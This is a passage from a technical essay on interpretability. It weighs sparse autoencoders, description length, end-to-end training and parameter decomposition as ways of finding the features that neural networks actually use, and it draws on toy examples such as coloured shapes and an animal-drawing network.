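Memorising the data therefore takes slightly more bits than sending it raw. The SAE misses 7% of the variance, so its total should be compared with that of a code allowed the same error. Sending isotropic Gaussian vectors in 768 dimensions with that much error takes at least 384 · log₂(1/0.07), or about 1,473 bits per vector. The SAE uses only 5% fewer bits than that, or about 25% fewer with a code that doesn't encode the order of the active latents. Real activations aren't isotropic, so a code that used their covariance would also need fewer than 1,473 bits, and a fair test of description length needs the same covariance-matched control as variance explained.

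Description length helps rule out bad dictionaries. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and compared the ones that had the same reconstruction error. The SAE with the shortest description length had atoms that looked like pen strokes. Sparser SAEs had atoms close to whole digits, and denser ones had atoms that were small fragments of digits.

But a short code need not use the network's variables. Suppose "red" and "triangle" each occur on 10% of inputs, and we encode every latent separately. If they occur independently, two latents take 0.938 bits per input, while three exclusive latents ("red only", "triangle only" and "red triangle") take 0.954. The two separate features therefore give the shorter code, although the three latents are sparser. If 90% of red things are triangles, the three latents take 0.598 bits and give the shorter code. The choice depends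 on how often the properties occur together in the data, not on what the network does with them.

The preferred dictionary also depends on the coding scheme. Take the nine coloured shapes in six dimensions, with every strength equal to 1, so that coefficients take no bits. By the formula above, the six-atom dictionary takes 2 log₂ 6 ≈ 5.17 bits per input and the nine-atom dictionary takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17. The three extra atoms add 126 bits, which the larger dictionary saves back after 63 inputs. However, if the code for the six-atom dictionary specifies one of three colours and then one of three shapes, it also takes 3.17 bits per input, and the six-atom dictionary gives the shorter total description. To use this scheme, we would have to know already that the atoms fall into two groups of three.

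Penalising atoms during training doesn't remove the problem. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds a penalty for each atom equal to its largest coefficient anywhere in the data. For the coloured shapes, this penalty totals 6 with six atoms and 12.7 with nine. But it is counted only once for the whole dataset, while the nine atoms' advantage in L1 norm grows with every input, so with enough data the nine atoms have the lower total loss.

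### The arrangement of the directions

A dictionary can also leave out structure that the network uses. Language models place the days of the week around a circle in the right order, and related SAE latents tend to have similar atoms. Later layers could use this arrangement, for instance to count forward from Monday. Giving each feature a new random direction would destroy the arrangement, even if every feature stayed active on the same inputs. If the superposition hypothesis were a complete description, this change would do no harm to a network with suitably adjusted weights, because the hypothesis says that feature directions should overlap as little as possible, but not which feature should have which direction.

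Adding the cosines between all pairs of atoms to the hypothesis would specify the atoms' arrangement up to a rotation, but it wouldn't explain that arrangement. For 25,000 atoms, it would also take about 312 million numbers. It is unclear how common such structure is. Researchers looked through about 2,000 groups of latents from the language model Mistral 7B and found clear shapes only for days and months, but they relied on two-dimensional plots, which could hide more complicated shapes.

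An SAE could also succeed without finding the network's units because of how activation vectors are arranged. If nearby vectors have similar meanings, inputs about boats will cluster, and so will inputs about blue things. An SAE could find both clusters even if the network computed with positions in activation space and had no "boat" or "blue" variable.

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaces single atoms with blocks of atoms. Only a few blocks are active on any input, but an active block can contribute any point in its subspace. On artificial data made by adding points from known curves and surfaces, the blocks recovered 93–97% of each shape's variance, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. On activations from the vision model DINOv3, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions, and the concepts they found typically had two to four dimensions.

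Rotating the axes within a block changes neither the reconstruction nor the number of active blocks. If activations have this structure, charge B is correct about the atoms inside a block, and only the block could be identifiable. The superposition hypothesis would then have to change, because its features would be blocks instead of single directions, but a layer could still hold more blocks than could all be orthogonal to each other.

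### Changing activations and predicting the output

We can test what a network uses by changing an activation and checking whether the output changes as a decomposition predicts. Being able to read a property off the activations is much weaker evidence that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Hänni and colleagues that, if a layer is wide enough and has suitable random weights, a linear map can read out from it whether any two sparse on-off features are both active. A successful readout of "red and triangle" therefore doesn't show that the network learned or uses that combination.

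However, an edit can succeed even when the network has no variable matching the latent we edit. One example is the animal-drawing network that Lucius Bushnaq proposed in the comments on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* by ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023). Suppose its SAE has one latent per animal. If we remove "elephant" and add "giraffe", the network draws a giraffe. It has no giraffe variable, but the giraffe atom sets all fifty numbers to a giraffe's values.

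Combinations that don't occur in the data are more informative. If we set "giraffe" and "elephant" to half strength each, the fifty numbers are halfway between those for the two animals, and the network should draw a single animal with an intermediate shape. A network with a separate drawing routine for each animal would more likely draw both or neither.

The unicorn is a harder test because the catalogue of animals has no atom for it. If the catalogue has enough varied animals, some combination of their atoms equals the unicorn's activation vector, but that combination will generally need about fifty atoms, some with negative coefficients. The researcher would need to know all fifty entries of the vector to work out the coefficients, so the catalogue can't be used to predict the vector.

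A commenter on the debate between ryan_greenblatt and colleagues proposed another standard, a small set of variables that almost completely determines the outcome. In the drawing network, we could hold the fifty numbers fixed, change everything else in the layer and check that the drawing stays the same. This would show that the fifty numbers are sufficient, but not that furriness and size are the right axes, since any fifty independent mixtures of the numbers would pass too. To test the axes, we would have to look at how later layers use each one.

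Shi and colleagues review a dispute about small networks that interventions have cleared up. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. It had a lower loss than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that it computed more functions than it had neurons. In 2026, Bhagat and colleagues showed that the network's fixed connections had added a linear mixture of the features to its task, and that the network lost its advantage when they removed the mixture.

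Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network without the mixture, using the fourth power of the errors instead of the square. Features did share neurons in this network, with each feature using five to seven neurons and each neuron serving 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's activity pattern onto another feature's neurons, the largest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. They also replaced the weights with a pattern described by three numbers, and the loss was 13% higher than the trained network's. Three simpler baselines had losses 26 to 56 times as high. This is strong evidence for the proposed mechanism, because they predicted the edit's effect and could rebuild the computation. But they knew the 100 features in advance, which nobody does for a language model.

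In a language model, it is often unclear what an edit should do. Commenters defending *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* pointed out that an edit along a direction close to the model's own feature could work nearly as well as an edit along the feature itself. For example, if the "red triangle" direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the "red" direction, adding the "red triangle" direction will make the model's output redder.

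Superposition also makes it harder to edit one feature without affecting others. If later layers read each feature by its dot product with the activation vector, an edit that changes only one readout has to be perpendicular to all the other feature directions. When those other directions span the space, only the zero vector meets this condition, so every edit also changes some other readout. The network may suppress small changes in a later nonlinear step, as it does with ordinary interference, but large edits can have side effects even along a correct direction. Side effects are therefore only weak evidence against a feature.

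### Training the dictionary on downstream effects

Researchers could use the network's later computation to find the dictionary instead of only testing it afterwards. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that they probably have to. In one of its examples, a network approximates x² with a weighted sum of ten hidden neurons, each of which applies a ReLU to a multiple of x plus a constant. As x varies, the ten activations trace a bent path through ten-dimensional space, but the output depends on only one direction, given by the ten weights. The path alone doesn't show which direction that is, so an SAE will divide the path into pieces.

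The problem is harder to notice in a larger network. The post describes a hypothetical network in which 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions, with ten neurons for each function, so each neuron serves 20 functions on average. An SAE could find many directions that each seem related to one function because their activity depends on the same inputs as that function, but few of them might match the directions that later layers read.

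A commenter replied that the right direction in the small example is easy to find from gradients, because the gradient of the output with respect to the ten activations is always a multiple of the ten weights. This supports the post's argument, since the gradient contains information about later computation. Another commenter thought such artefacts would do little harm, because the extra latents would still be active on inputs where the network needs x², and researchers could look for x² itself later in the network.

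An end-to-end SAE is one way to use this information in training. Its loss measures how much the model's output changes when the reconstruction replaces the activations, so representing structure that later layers ignore does less to reduce the loss. In the example with ten neurons, the SAE could represent the one useful direction and drop the other nine.

Preserving the output doesn't determine which dictionary to choose for the coloured shapes, though. The six-atom and nine-atom dictionaries both leave every output unchanged, so the sparsity penalty still favours the nine-atom one. The same is true of the animal catalogue. The post's writers agreed in the comments that standard transcoders have this problem too, as do crosscoders, which fit one code to several layers.

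The post suggests a stricter criterion, choosing the features that make the network's causal graph simplest. In the coloured-shapes example, suppose later layers have one output for each colour and one for each shape. With the six original atoms, each atom affects one output, so the graph has six connections. With the nine composed atoms, each atom affects a colour output and a shape output, so the graph has 18. Now suppose later layers produce a different word for each coloured shape. The graph then has nine connections with the nine atoms and 18 with the six, because each word depends on a colour and a shape. The criterion therefore selects the six atoms for the first network and the nine for the second, even if the two networks have identical activation vectors. A method that uses only activations could not make this distinction.

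This criterion isn't easy to apply. One of the post's defenders reported that training with a related penalty, which encourages each latent to have few effects, was brittle and difficult.

### Decomposing the weights

Another approach starts from the weights, which determine what the network does with any activation vector. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) used description length to choose a decomposition of the weights instead of the activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that requires less compute, is less sensitive to its settings, and recovers known mechanisms in toy models more accurately.

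Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended it to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They write each weight matrix as a sum of pieces. Each piece takes the dot product of the activation vector x with a direction v and multiplies another direction u by the result, which adds u(v · x) to the matrix's output. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

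A second network predicts how necessary each piece is at each token, from 0 to 1. Training pushes these values down but also requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when the unnecessary pieces are removed, wholly or partly, in any combination. Removing them all at once would be too weak a test, because two pieces with large opposite effects could cancel. Trying every combination is impossible, so training uses random ones and ones an optimiser chooses to change the output as much as possible.

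This makes composed features harder to learn than in an SAE. In the coloured shapes example, no direction v responds with 1 to red triangles and 0 to the other eight shapes. "Red triangle" plus "blue circle" is the same vector as "red circle" plus "blue triangle", so the responses would have to satisfy 1 + 0 = 0 + 0. An SAE's encoder avoids this by setting small responses to zero, but a piece of a weight matrix has no such threshold. A piece for red triangles would also respond to other shapes, and removing it on those inputs would change the output unless a later step suppressed the response.

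In the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues found 9,972 pieces in use across 24 matrices, of which an average of 205 were needed at each token. The table shows the model's loss on new text when they ran it with different pieces. The last column gives the share of the original training compute at which the model had the same loss.

| Pieces in the model | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
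| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unnecessary pieces removed at random, often partly | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with some predicted importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with predicted importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

About 2% of the pieces therefore reproduce most of the model's behaviour at a given token, but the loss they fail to recover corresponds to a large share of the model's training. The decomposition also fails a harder test, in which Bushnaq and colleagues had an optimiser choose which unnecessary pieces to remove. The divergence between the model's predictions before and after removal (zero if identical) was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps and 25 after 160. They argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but a divergence of 25 means that some combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces matter a great deal.

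At the same sparsity, the method preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders trained in the usual way. That advantage disappeared in a comparison across a range of matching training objectives, though the transcoders did worse on objectives they weren't trained on.

Each matrix has about 416 pieces on average, fewer than the 768 dimensions of the model's residual stream, so the number of pieces isn't direct evidence for superposition. However, several matrices read from the same stream, so together they could still use more than 768 directions.

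Charge B also applies to weights, because a matrix can be decomposed into such pieces in many ways. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a toy network where eight groups of eight circuits write to or read from shared neurons, and the pieces for each group add up to a single piece. The requirement to use few pieces gives no reason to separate the pieces within a group, so the researchers added a penalty on pieces that are needed often. In the language model, some pieces still seemed to combine two unrelated computations, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. The researchers regard pieces that meet all their requirements as strong candidates for the network's true mechanisms, if one accepts that such mechanisms exist.

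Some readers of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* doubted that weights could replace activations. One commenter noted that the same weights might be safe on one kind of input and dangerous on another, so researchers have to study the data to learn what a variable stands for. This is a good reason to use both weights and activations, and Bushnaq and colleagues interpret each piece of their decomposition by looking at the text on which the network needs it.

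### Choosing the inputs

There is one setting where a theorem identifies more directions than dimensions from what a function does. Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, considers functions of the form

f(x) = σ₁(v₁ · x) + … + σₘ(vₘ · x),

where each vᵢ is a direction in n dimensions and each response σᵢ is an unknown function of one number. The researcher can choose any x and observe f(x), with a small error. Liu's algorithm recovers the directions, up to sign and a chosen accuracy, under these conditions:

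- Each response has a bounded slope and is zero at zero. (Subtracting a constant from f takes care of the second part.)
- The sine of the angle between any two directions is at least some γ > 0.
- The error in the observations is below a limit that shrinks polynomially as m, n, the largest slope, 1/γ, the range of inputs or the desired accuracy grows.
- The response along a direction differs noticeably from every straight line. The algorithm can miss directions that don't meet this condition.

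The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in the same quantities. No condition requires sparsity or nearly orthogonal directions.

The last condition is necessary because linear responses merge. The sum a(v₁ · x) + b(v₂ · x) equals (av₁ + bv₂) · x, so no experiment could separate v₁ from v₂. Nonlinear responses can be separated using the Fourier transform. A function that varies only along v is made up of waves along v, so its transform lies on a single line through the origin. Since f is a sum of m such functions, its transform lies on m lines, which the algorithm finds by repeatedly narrowing its search to the regions that contain the transform's weight. There can be more directions than dimensions because many lines can pass through the origin even in a space with few dimensions.

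Choosing the inputs makes a large difference. Liu cites evidence that no efficient algorithm can solve the general problem from random examples, even in much simpler cases. With the coloured shapes, a researcher who chooses the inputs could feed later layers a vector with some red and no shape, which the data never contains. In the drawing network, the researcher could use the unicorn as an input.

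This answers charges B and C for functions of this form, because the directions it returns are the ones the function uses. But the later layers of a language model combine features in more complicated ways than adding up separate responses. Some of the chosen inputs may also lie far from any activation vector the model produces, and the model's behaviour there may reveal little about how it handles text.

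A single feedforward sublayer in a standard transformer has the required form, apart from normalisation. Each of its outputs is a weighted sum of neurons, and each neuron applies a nonlinear function to a dot product with x plus a constant. Liu's algorithm would therefore recover the directions of the neurons' input weights, which researchers can already read from the model. If the network spreads one feature over several neurons, as in the approximation of x², researchers would still have to find out which neurons work together.
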